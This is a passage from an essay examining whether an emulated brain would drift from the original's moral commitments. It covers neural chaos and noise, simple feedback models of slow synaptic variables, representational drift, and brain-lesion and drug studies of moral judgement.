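A disturbance as large as the radius therefore has a 63 per cent chance of causing divergence. The radius shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons, so going from 10,000 neurons to the 86 billion of a human brain would make the tubes about 3,000 times narrower, if nothing else changed. This stability might absorb many rounding errors, but it would help little against a lost spike.

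How small errors grow also depends on how abruptly neurons start their spikes. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, built a model neuron whose spikes could begin gradually or abruptly. When spikes began gradually, many neurons contributed to the chaos all the time. When they began abruptly, the network was nearly stable for long periods, and differences grew in short bursts, when a neuron received an input just as it was starting to fire. Sufficiently abrupt spikes removed the chaos in networks of inhibitory neurons, but not in networks with strong enough excitation. Engelken and colleagues think real cortical neurons are in the range that produces short bursts. An emulated brain might therefore diverge from the original intermittently, with quiet periods in which small errors fade.

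Single neurons can also affect what an animal does. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, then made one neuron at a time fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded significantly more often than without stimulation, although stimulation produced a response in only 5 per cent of trials on average. The effect varied greatly between cells. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, later found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron could improve detection of a sensation.

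Other results suggest that this sensitivity has limits. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating single cells in the thalamus produces no such response. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues used light to activate chosen excitatory neurons in mice and found that the animals needed about 14 active neurons to notice anything. The experiments also didn't test a lasting disposition. In all of them, the animals were deciding whether they had felt something very faint, the kind of decision a stray spike is most likely to tip.

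### The brain's own noise as the standard

Because of chaos, Sandberg and Bostrom don't require an emulation to follow the original's exact path. On a strict definition, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. A simulation of a chaotic system can't do this for long, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. But the brain produces meaningful states despite its noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation's errors be smaller than that noise.

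The biological brain couldn't meet the strict definition either. If somebody restored it twice to exactly the same state, different synapses would fail to release transmitter each time, and the two histories would diverge.

The model of rat cortex gives some idea of how much error the softer standard allows. Nolte and colleagues injected random currents of different strengths into the model's neurons. Synaptic noise already made the runs diverge, and the currents sped this up only when they changed the neurons' voltages by more than about 1 millivolt. An emulation with realistic synaptic noise could therefore contain random errors far larger than ordinary rounding errors without diverging any sooner.

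The softer standard depends on scale separation, the assumption that a modeller can ignore details below some level. This can hold when processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed. A programmer can predict what a computer will calculate without tracking the currents in its circuits, because the circuits treat a whole range of voltages as the same 0 or 1. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, since what happens at the smallest scale affects the largest. In the brain, Sandberg and Bostrom think a modeller might be able to replace the detailed chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule, or track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a modeller could ignore individual neurons and follow only small columns of them.

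Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of scale separation is only that the larger scale is not "functionally sensitive" to the smaller one, so the experiments on single neurons do not necessarily refute it. They themselves cite Houweling and Brecht's rats as evidence that very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. A stray molecule might determine whether a rat responds on one trial without changing how often it responds over a thousand trials.

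Refuting scale separation in this sense would require showing that details too fine for any workable model change how likely a brain is to behave in a given way. Suppose two brains had the same wiring, synaptic strengths and chemical concentrations, but different arrangements of individual proteins. If one consistently kept promises that the other broke, a model that represented only concentrations could not emulate both. The refutation would need a similar case for every level of detail that a computer could handle. Nobody has found such a case, though it hasn't been possible to look for one in a whole brain.

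### Weather and climate

Weather is chaotic too. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Oxford on a particular afternoon next year, but can say that July will probably be warmer than January. Climate is made up of averages and ranges, which don't depend on the exact path the weather takes. Two runs of a good climate model will produce different weather on almost every afternoon but similar averages for July.

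A moral commitment is a pattern across many possible choices, so an emulation can keep it without matching the original's every choice. Suppose a person finds a wallet in the street, and we could replay the moment 100 times with different noise in the person's brain. The person hands in the wallet in 99 of the replays. An emulation that also hands it in 99 times has kept the commitment, even if its one lapse comes in a different replay. If it hands the wallet in only 90 times, its commitment is weaker, even if it does the right thing on the one occasion anyone sees.

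Simulated networks support the idea that the exact path can change while the averages stay the same. When Monteforte and Wolf suppressed one spike, the network produced about one extra spike elsewhere, and its overall firing rate hardly changed. Engelken and colleagues drastically altered the strength and character of the chaos with almost no effect on how often or how irregularly neurons fired. In the model of rat cortex, voltages diverged within milliseconds, but most neurons' spike counts per second varied less between runs than purely random spiking would.

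Sensory input can also bring diverging runs closer together. When Nolte and colleagues fed the model signals recorded from a rat's thalamus as its whiskers moved, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run. Even in the cortical layer that received the most of these signals, they arrived through only 7 per cent of the connections to its neurons, but connections within the cortex spread the effect. Consistent with this result, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* that neurons in living mice responded to touch with much less variation than random firing would produce, often the theoretical minimum. An emulation and its original might therefore have closely matching sensations when they touch the same object, while their private thoughts have nothing in common.

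The comparison with climate is weaker once learning is included, because a brain's activity changes its synapses, and these changes can alter its long-run averages. When Izhikevich and Edelman first started their model without noise, its activity always died out within seconds. They then ran it for 30 simulated minutes while the synapses learned, adding noise in the form of random transmitter releases to keep the neurons active. The learning changed the network enough that it stayed active when they switched the noise off.

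Divergence can therefore have lasting consequences for a person. A chance difference in activity might lead one run of an emulation to accept a job that another run turns down, and ten years later the two might disagree about what people owe their employers. The original could have changed in the same way, and the change isn't value drift if the person would accept those ten years of experience as grounds for it.

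### The objection that neural noise is too wild to copy

All of this assumes that a computer can reproduce the brain's noise, which the philosopher Corry Shores doubts. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) argues that noise helps the brain, because a neuron that is sometimes "wrong" can find better connections, and that digital noise may be a poor substitute for the continuous variation of a physical system. Shores also cites findings that neural noise is 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild randomness", in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts and each event can have effects long afterwards.

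Shores illustrates the problem with a slot machine. A perfect physical copy would give the same results as the original, so anyone with the copy could predict the original. A copy that gave its own unpredictable results would preserve the most important property of a slot machine, but it would not match the original. A brain with wild noise presents the same choice. If the emulation has its own wild noise, Shores thinks, it could "veer off wildly" from the original and become an entirely different person.

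Shores is right that noise can be useful. Izhikevich and Edelman needed it to keep their network active until learning had adjusted the synapses. But their noise was simulated, and it worked. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a random number generator to be good enough if its sequence takes long enough to repeat, unless the brain's noise contains "hidden variables", meaning that the apparent noise carries information. They know of no evidence that it does.

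A computer can simulate wild noise too. A programmer can approximate 1/f noise by adding random signals that fluctuate on different timescales, and can make extreme events as common as they are in the data. 1/f noise and frequent extreme events are separate properties, since 1/f noise can also follow an ordinary bell curve. The variation in a real neuron is also limited, unlike in Mandelbrot's mathematics, because the neuron's voltage and firing rate stay within physical bounds.

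The objection still raises a practical problem, because builders have to reproduce the character of the noise as well as its strength. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that its exact spectrum may matter. An emulation whose noise had the right strength but no slow fluctuations might have unusually even moods, and adding more of the same noise would not fix that error in the model.

Shores's conclusion about identity applies to biological people as well. If wild noise could turn an emulation into somebody else, it could have done the same to the original over the same years. An emulation doesn't need to reproduce exactly what the original would have done, just as a replacement slot machine needs the same odds as the old one but not the same results.

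### Why bias is different

There is also a more general argument that random errors are a poor reason to refuse an emulation, however the brain works. Suppose these errors affect an emulation's neurons about as much as the random motion of molecules affects neurons in a brain. If that motion makes little difference to what people think and decide, the errors should make little difference to the emulation. If it makes a great difference, chance already has a large influence on people, and it is hard to see why anybody should prefer the random effects of heat to those of a computer's errors.

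Both suppositions are probably true of different things. Noise may determine what someone thinks about in the next minute, or whether a rat reports a faint sensation, while having little effect on a commitment that holds in 99 replays out of 100. If noise determines a particular choice, we learn little about the person's values from that choice. However, people have long experience of how biological brains change over a lifetime and none of how emulations do, so errors that look harmless over a few seconds might have unfamiliar effects over decades.

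The argument also depends on the errors being as random as thermal noise. So does Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, although they apply it to errors in parameters, which stay the same from one moment to the next. A climate model that made the sun 1 per cent too bright would produce believable weather every day but the wrong climate. Similarly, a small constant error in how an emulated brain responds to reward could leave its activity looking normal at every moment while making some choices more likely than they should be.

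If that error made the emulation keep the wallet in 10 of 100 replays, where the original would keep it in one, each lapse would still be something the original might have done. An operator who judged the emulation's choices one at a time, by whether the original might have made them, would pass all of them.

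## When small errors build up and when they are corrected

The 2011 commenter who expected an emulation's errors either to compound within minutes or to be suppressed by negative feedback thought that strong feedback might even make a slow build-up impossible. This works for a single quantity that is either very unstable or very stable. Let e be the size of an error, and suppose it changes at a rate proportional to itself:

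de/dt = a·e.

If a is large and positive, the error grows exponentially, as the difference between two chaotic runs does. If a is large and negative, the error soon dies away. If a is close to zero, an old error neither grows nor shrinks, and each new error adds to it. A bias that shifts a quantity by 1 per cent of its original value each year shifts it by 10 per cent in a decade, perhaps without anything going visibly wrong at any point.

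A brain also has many quantities, each with its own a. After a small disturbance, a neuron's voltage returns to normal within a fraction of a second, while a synapse can keep a change for months. An emulation could therefore correct errors in its firing rates very quickly but hardly correct errors in its synapses at all. Value drift would have to take place in the slow variables, which are the quantities that change over days to years and shape behaviour. Another participant in the 2011 discussion suggested something close to this middle case, that a flawed emulation might resemble a person with slightly altered brain chemistry.

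### A slow variable with noise, bias and feedback

Take one slow variable, x, such as the average strength of a group of synapses. In a simple model with noise, bias and feedback, x changes over a short time dt by

dx = [−k(x − x₀) + b]dt + σdW.

- x₀ is the set level, the value towards which feedback pulls x.
- k is the strength of this restoring feedback. Left to itself, a deviation from x₀ shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in 1/k years.
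- b is the bias, a constant push in one direction.
- σ is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random step that averages zero and has a variance of dt.

Suppose many runs of the model start at x₀. The noise cancels out in their average, which after t years is

x₀ + (b/k)(1 − exp(−kt)).

Feedback gets stronger as x moves away from x₀, and at a distance of b/k it balances the bias, so the average settles at x₀ + b/k. Individual runs scatter around that average with a standard deviation that levels off at σ/√(2k).

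Without feedback, k is zero and the errors keep building up. The average shifts by bt, while the spread grows only as σ√t because random steps partly cancel. A walker who takes a hundred steps in random directions typically ends up about ten steps from the start, compared with a hundred if every step is in the same direction.

The table uses b = 0.01 per year, k = 0.1 per year and σ = 0.1 per square root of a year. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for a moral commitment. One unit of x could be the typical difference between two people.

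| Years | Average shift without feedback | Spread without feedback | Average shift with feedback | Spread with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

In the first year, the noise is ten times as large as the bias, and feedback makes almost no difference. Without feedback, the bias equals the noise after (σ/b)² = 100 years and is about three times as large after 1,000. A real synapse would reach some physical limit long before x had shifted by ten times the difference between two people, but by the time it reached that limit, the person's values might have changed beyond recognition. With feedback, the same bias never shifts the average by more than 0.1.

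A biological person with this bias and no feedback would usually die before the bias's accumulated effect exceeded that of the noise. An emulation has no natural lifespan, and one that ran 100 times faster than a brain would experience a century in a year.

Much of the movement in the table might not be error, because the original brain is noisy too and ageing may push its slow variables in one direction. An emulation is inaccurate only to the extent that its bias, noise, feedback or set level differs from the original's. A little extra noise matters little because the squares of independent random contributions add. If the original's σ is 0.1 and the computer contributes noise of 0.01, the total is √(0.1² + 0.01²), or about 0.1005, an increase of half a per cent. Biases, however, add directly, so if ageing already pushes x by 0.01 a year and an error pushes it by another 0.01 in the same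 direction, the emulation shifts twice as fast as the original would have.

### Several stable states

The equation has one set level, but some systems have several. A light switch springs back if pressed gently, but stays in its new position if pressed past the middle. We can model a slow variable of this kind by replacing the pull towards x₀ with a landscape of valleys separated by ridges. The variable tends to roll downhill, and noise shakes it about. It usually stays near the bottom of one valley, but occasionally a large fluctuation carries it over a ridge.

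If the noise is weak, the average wait before a jump is roughly proportional to

exp(2H/σ²),

where H is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. Small changes in the noise therefore have large effects. Suppose that 2H/σ² is 10. Raising σ by a tenth makes jumps more than five times as frequent, whereas with a single set level it would widen the spread by only a tenth. Bias can tilt the landscape and lower the ridge on one side. Lowering it by a fifth makes jumps in that direction about seven times as frequent.

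After a jump, feedback holds the variable in its new valley as it did in the old one, so it could turn a brief accident into a lasting change. Extra noise, which is nearly harmless around a single set level, could therefore matter a good deal.

*Co-existence of synaptic plasticity and metastable dynamics in a spiking model* describes a simulated network whose neurons form clusters and whose activity jumps between discrete states at seemingly random times. These jumps are in momentary activity, and the average strengths of the synapses changed far more slowly after training. The network's memories also survived occasional large changes in single synapses, apparently because each memory depended on the combined behaviour of many synapses. Nobody has shown that a moral commitment has several stable states, or that noise alone could move a person from one to another.

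### Synapses do not stay as they are

Whether real slow variables have restoring feedback is partly an empirical question, and the best data are on synapses. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny protrusions from a neuron's branches. Larger spines generally carry stronger synapses, so researchers can track a synapse's strength by photographing its spine repeatedly.

Loewenstein, Kuras and Rumpel (2011), in *Multiplicative Dynamics Underlie the Emergence of the Log-Normal Distribution of Spine Sizes*, photographed the auditory cortex, which processes sound, through small glass windows in the skulls of mice. They did this six times at four-day intervals and analysed 579 spines that were present throughout. Over the 20 days, about 70 per cent of these spines changed in size by at least half. Larger spines changed by larger amounts, roughly in proportion to their size.

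The spread of spine sizes stayed the same because large spines tended to shrink and small ones tended to grow. If each spine had followed its own random walk, the spread would have kept increasing. Measurement error can create a false impression of shrinking and growing, since a spine that looks too large in one photograph will probably look smaller in the next. But Loewenstein and colleagues photographed some spines twice within minutes and found that measurement error accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation.

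They described the changes using the equation above without the bias term, which is called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. To model the logarithm of each spine's size, they needed the sum of two such processes, one with a time constant (1/k) of about 3 days and the other of about 212 days. The slower process has a k of 1.7 per year, 17 times the value in the table. So synapses seem to have fairly strong restoring feedback.

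This feedback can correct errors across the whole population of synapses, but it would not preserve a person, because it gradually erases learned differences between individual synapses. In the fitted model, it pulls every spine toward the same level, the average for all spines. If learning has made a synapse unusually strong, the feedback weakens it toward that average. About 37 per cent of the slower part of its deviation would remain after 212 days, and less than 1 per cent after three years.

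Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, similarly conclude that turnover, the constant formation, loss and alteration of synapses, would by itself gradually return learned synaptic strengths to their initial state and make the animal forget. Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein (2017), in *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections*, review evidence that synapses change considerably even without learning. They regard this as a fundamental challenge to the theory that memories last because particular synaptic changes last.

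Neurons also have a more general kind of feedback called homeostatic plasticity, which keeps their activity near a set level. A neuron that has been too quiet for some time can become more excitable or strengthen its inputs, and one that has been too active can do the reverse. In one well-known form, the neuron multiplies the strengths of all its inputs by the same factor, so inputs of 1, 2 and 4 might become 0.5, 1 and 2. The neuron then fires less but keeps whatever it has stored in the ratios between its inputs.

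For the same reason, this scaling cannot repair an error in the ratios. Suppose a faulty learning rule slowly changes connection strengths of 1, 2 and 4 into 2, 2 and 3. The total is still 7, so if the inputs are equally active, the neuron's overall activity stays the same and the scaling has nothing to correct. Homeostatic plasticity can therefore keep an emulated brain from falling silent or having seizures while its stored content changes.

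Memories last in spite of all this, so something must preserve them. Susman, Brenner and Barak (2019), in *Stable memory with unstable synapses*, explore the possibility that a memory resides in a global component of the network's connections, which can persist while individual connections fluctuate. In their account, a memory must also survive the stabilising homeostatic mechanisms. If they are right, a random error in one emulated synapse would matter very little, but an error in a rule that applies to every synapse could alter the global component.

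### Neural codes that change while behaviour does not

Changes in synapses often change neurons' activity. In representational drift, neurons gradually change how they respond to the same stimulus or task while the animal's behaviour stays stable. This drift is a change in the brain's code and not, by itself, a change in values, but it shows how much can change inside a brain without changing what the animal does.

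Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained mice to run through a virtual maze. The mice saw white or black walls at the start, ran along a corridor with no further clues, and had to turn left after white and right after black. The researchers followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links what an animal sees to what it does. Switching this region off reduced the mice's accuracy from about 85 per cent to just above chance, which showed that they needed it for the task.

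The mice performed well for weeks, but their neurons changed roles. A neuron that fired halfway down the corridor might later fire near the end, or stop responding to the maze, while others took its place. Many neurons' activity indicated which type of trial the mouse was in, but only about 2 per cent of them did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and few switched from one type to the other.

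Researchers have since found representational drift in many animals and brain regions. Van der Veldt and colleagues conclude that drift is fastest in the hippocampus, which is important for recent memories, and slower in regions more directly involved in sensing or movement. Exceptions include bats whose neurons keep very stable maps of familiar flight routes. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* extends the finding to people.

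A very small network shows how behaviour can survive such changes. Suppose a signal passes through two synapses in a row, with strengths w₁ and w₂, so that

output = w₁ × w₂ × input.

If a signal passes through two synapses in series and each multiplies it by its strength, strengths of 2 and 3 give the same output as strengths of 6 and 1, although the activity between the synapses is three times as large in the second case. The strengths can drift anywhere along the curve w₁w₂ = 6 without changing what the network does. A process that corrects errors in the output would push the strengths back toward the curve, but it would not correct drift along it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates the same effect in larger networks. A random walk among equivalent solutions changed the networks' internal activity without changing what they computed, and a decoder fitted to the original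 activity soon became inaccurate.

Some representational drift is not of this kind, so an emulation's synapses may not be able to differ greatly from the original's without affecting its values. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed the recordings of the mice in the maze. They calculated weighted sums of the neurons' activity that gave the mouse's position, speed and direction. Each sum stood in for a neuron that receives signals from the region through synapses of fixed strength. Weights fitted to one day's recordings were less accurate on days further from it.

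Readout weights fitted to several days at once did better than they would have if the code had changed at random, so something constrained the drift, but not enough to make a fixed readout reliable. To keep up with the code, the readout had to change its weights by only about 12 to 25 per cent between sessions, which Rule and colleagues consider biologically achievable. A simple learning rule could make these changes using only each synapse's current strength and the readout's recent errors.

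Studies disagree somewhat about how far the codes can drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues define representational drift as change that accumulates and does not return to its starting point. In *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025), the differences between sessions hardly depended on how far apart the sessions were, as if the code were moving within a restricted space. Accumulating change resembles the equation without feedback, while restricted movement resembles the equation with feedback. Different regions may well follow different patterns, and recordings that last weeks cannot rule out feedback that takes years to act.

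Not all the apparent drift comes from changing synapses. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how animals sample a stimulus, and *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism that doesn't require synapses to change. These findings make the biological brain look somewhat steadier than the recordings alone suggest, but they don't explain how it preserves memories despite the changes in spines.

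### What corrects the readout

The learning rule that Rule and colleagues tested needs an error signal. In the experiment, the researchers could compare the readout's estimate of the mouse's position with the mouse's real position. A living mouse gets a similar signal when it misjudges its position and runs into a wall or misses its reward.

The error signal for a moral commitment is harder to identify. If an emulated person gradually becomes more willing to break promises, friends' complaints and the person's own guilt could push the commitment back towards its old level. But friends see only some of the broken promises, and guilt depends on the same brain that has changed. If the change also makes the person feel less guilty, the correction weakens as the error grows. This is an inference from how error correction works, and no experiment has tested it on moral commitments.

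A brain might compensate for representational drift without an error signal. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, designed a readout that updates itself based on which neurons tend to be active together. In simulations, it remained accurate long after a fixed readout had become useless. It worked better with larger populations of neurons, because a mistake about one neuron could be detected from the activity of the others.

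It also worked better when a few neurons changed abruptly than when all of them changed slightly, because a small change is easy to mistake for noise. Micou and O'Leary then found many abrupt changes in recordings from mice. They estimated with their model that sudden jumps accounted for about 74 per cent of the changes in the parietal cortex and about 58 per cent in the visual cortex, where the code drifted more slowly. They call these results preliminary. If brains do rely on such jumps, an emulation that spread the same amount of change evenly over all its neurons would make that change harder for its readouts to follow.

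Two weaknesses of the simulated readout could also apply to an emulated person. The readout bases each day's estimates on the previous day's, so its mistakes can build up. It also relies on patterns of shared activity, which show only how neurons are tuned relative to one another. Each simulated neuron preferred a certain direction, and the readout could work out that two neurons' preferences were 30 degrees apart, but it needed its earlier estimates to know which way either of them pointed. If all its estimates rotated together, the patterns would not reveal the mistake.

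Values might have a similar weakness, though this is only an analogy. A person can check whether they still think theft is worse than lying, but it is much harder to check whether both seem slightly less serious than they did ten years ago. Micou and O'Leary's readout also cannot reliably distinguish drift in the code from a change in the outside world. Similarly, someone who finds a lie less troubling than before may be unsure whether they have changed or the lie is less harmful.

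### The feedback has to be copied too

An emulation's restoring feedback would be part of the model, so the builders could get it wrong. If they make a set level too high by δ, the variable will end up too high by δ, however strong the feedback is. In the equation, the mistake has the same effect as a permanent bias of b = kδ. The feedback strength k affects only how quickly the variable shifts. With δ = 0.3 and k = 0.1 per year, the shift is about 0.03 after one year and 0.19 after ten. With k = 50 per year, it is almost complete within a month.

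The 2011 commenter was therefore partly right. A mistake in a variable's set level shows its full effect early if the feedback is strong, probably while the builders are still testing the emulation, but can take decades to do so if the feedback is weak. Weak feedback also gives less protection against other errors. Halving the feedback strength, k, doubles the lasting shift from any bias and widens the spread by about 41 per cent.

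Builders could weaken the feedback without realising it. In *Homeostatic Plasticity Achieved by Incorporation of Random Fluctuations and Soft-Bounded Hebbian Plasticity*, random fluctuations in a model's synapses help keep its activity stable. An engineer who removed them to make an emulation more predictable might also remove some of its feedback. Rounding that discards small updates to a synapse would discard small corrections too.

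The strength of the feedback can depend on an animal's surroundings. *Environmental enrichment enhances patterning and remodeling of synaptic nanoarchitecture* compared mice in ordinary cages with mice in more stimulating ones. In both groups, large spines tended to shrink and small ones to grow. A protein that marks the receiving side of a synapse showed the same tendency, but its strength differed between the groups. An emulation with accurate equations might therefore still produce the wrong feedback if its virtual surroundings were dull.

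One part of the brain can also control how fast the neural code in another part drifts. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal system, while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual places. This markedly reduced drift in CA1, a downstream region. So an error in one emulated region could make the code in another drift too quickly or too slowly, even if the builders had modelled the second region perfectly.

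Working feedback can also hide errors. If the builders made one type of excitatory synapse 10 per cent too strong, homeostatic plasticity could scale down all of a neuron's inputs until the neuron fired at its normal rate. The neuron would then pass a test of its firing rate, but inputs of the faulty type would still have too much influence relative to the others.

The slowest feedback would be the hardest to measure before the scan. Loewenstein and colleagues inferred a time constant of 212 days from 20 days of photographs, but they compared hundreds of spines and assumed they all shared one set level. To find the set level of something that takes ten years to recover in one person, builders would have a single example to study, and the usual kind of scan would destroy it.

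## Which changes in a brain alter moral judgement

An error that persists and grows can change a person's values only if it affects something that moral judgement depends on. The best evidence about what that might be comes from people whose brains have changed through injury, drugs or surgery.

An error could alter four things. Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then gets an invitation to the beach.

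- *Values.* The person no longer thinks there is anything wrong with breaking a promise.
- *Weights.* The person still thinks it is wrong, but a smaller temptation is now enough to outweigh it.
- *Ability to act.* The person fully intends to help, but can't resist the beach.
- *Beliefs and emotions.* The person wrongly believes that the friend has plenty of other helpers, or no longer feels guilty at the thought of letting the friend down.

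The friend carries the boxes alone in all four cases, so the behaviour doesn't show what has changed. A lasting change in values or weights is a change in a moral commitment. A false belief can leave the commitment intact, and the person will help next time if somebody corrects the belief. But one kind of change can lead to another. A person who never feels guilty about broken promises may eventually stop thinking that promises matter.

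### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps generate social emotions such as guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. Their general intelligence was largely intact, and earlier research suggests such patients still know the usual moral rules. But most of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

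The researchers gave 50 short scenarios to these patients, to 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and to 12 healthy people. Each scenario ended by asking whether the participant would take a particular action to achieve a particular result. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 scenarios with no moral content, or on the 11 "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They differed on the other 21, which were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. On these, the odds that a vmPFC patient would approve were 2.8 times those for a healthy person and 3.3 times those for a person with damage elsewhere.

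The whole difference came from 13 personal dilemmas on which the comparison groups did not all agree. In these, the patients' odds of approving of the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person approved in 40 per cent of such cases, a patient would approve in about 76 per cent. Every patient refused in all of the other eight personal dilemmas, which included abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

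Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, both to save lives and to avoid harming others. When these rules conflict, a healthy person's emotional reaction to the harm helps them decide. On this account, the damage removed an emotion that normally affects how people weigh their values, without changing the values the patients stated.

But reduced emotion can't be the whole explanation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes this as hard to reconcile with a simple loss of emotional response. It also points out that the game involves real money, while nobody has to act on an answer to a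 dilemma. Such answers are therefore a weak measure of commitment, because someone who approves of pushing a stranger in a hypothetical case might never do it.

The effects also depend on where the damage is. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with vmPFC damage chose between resting and exerting effort to earn rewards for themselves or somebody else. They put less effort into helping others than did 15 patients with damage elsewhere or 40 healthy people. This reduction came from damage near the midline, while damage further to the side made patients more helpful than those with damage outside the vmPFC. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides approved less often than healthy people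 of sacrificing one person to save others.

vmPFC damage may also leave a person willing to care about others but bad at it. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, expected 13 patients to avoid empathy when they had the choice. On each of 40 trials, participants could either focus on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with damage elsewhere and 37 per cent for healthy people. Yet such patients often have trouble recognising other people's emotions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, adds that they tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they can misjudge accidents and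 failed attempts to harm. A patient who misreads a situation in this way may treat people badly without having stopped caring about them.

Brain damage can also weaken persistence. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* reports that, among 23 people with brain lesions, those with vmPFC damage were less inclined to stick with a chosen goal once switching would have been better. This helped them in the experiment, but keeping a burdensome promise may require the same persistence.

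These injuries help to show where moral judgement is vulnerable, but because they destroyed whole pieces of tissue, they don't show how small an error could change it.

### Drugs and the price of a shock

Drugs cause much subtler changes. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) tested citalopram, an antidepressant that makes serotonin act for longer in the synapse. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 24 healthy volunteers took citalopram, a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline, each on a separate occasion. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that citalopram made the volunteers less willing to endorse harming one person to save many, but only in personal dilemmas. Almost all of the effect came from people who scored high on empathy.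 The same error in simulating serotonin might therefore change moral judgement in some emulated people but not in others.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues used real pain instead of imaginary deaths. Each volunteer made 172 choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but in half the trials an anonymous stranger would get the shocks. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out.

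They described each person's aversion to harm with a number, κ, between 0 and 1. If we leave out an adjustment for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the value of accepting Δs extra shocks for Δm extra pounds is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 will give up a lot of money to avoid a single shock. The two options are equally attractive when the payment per shock is κ/(1 − κ) pounds.

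In a study of 89 people, one dose of citalopram raised this price from 35p to 60p for shocks to the volunteers and from 44p to 73p for shocks to the stranger. The second increase corresponds to a rise in κ from about 0.31 to 0.42 and, judging by the published statistics, was about half a standard deviation. The drug's average effect was therefore smaller than many ordinary differences between people. Citalopram didn't change how much pain the volunteers could stand, and changes in mood didn't explain the result. This is the clearest example of a chemical altering weights, since people on the drug still wanted the money but wanted more of it for each shock.

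Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, had a weaker effect in a separate study of 86 people. Volunteers on placebo typically demanded about 10p more to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. On levodopa, volunteers showed no significant difference, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The result only narrowly reached statistical significance.

Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, again found that people were more reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own. The difference disappeared when the choices were about losing less money instead of gaining more, but a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin restored it. Changing how the money was described had much the same effect as levodopa, which suggests that κ depends on the situation and is not a fixed measure of a person's moral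 character.

Extra dopamine doesn't always make people more selfish, either. *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* (Talbot, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 patients on their usual dopamine drugs and again after they had missed a morning's dose. Participants could squeeze a handgrip to earn rewards for themselves or for a stranger. The drugs made them more willing to work for the stranger relative to themselves. The patients began with too little dopamine, and the task measured effort instead of harm, so the two results don't contradict each other. But given both results, a builder who knew only that an emulation had slightly too much dopamine couldn't tell whether it would become kinder or more selfish.

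Serotonin's effects are no easier to predict. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* notes that a single dose of a drug like citalopram can lower rather than raise serotonin in some brain areas that normally receive it. In *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition*, a drug that raised serotonin more directly seemed to make people less sensitive to losses, which does not fit easily with the idea that serotonin makes every bad outcome matter more.

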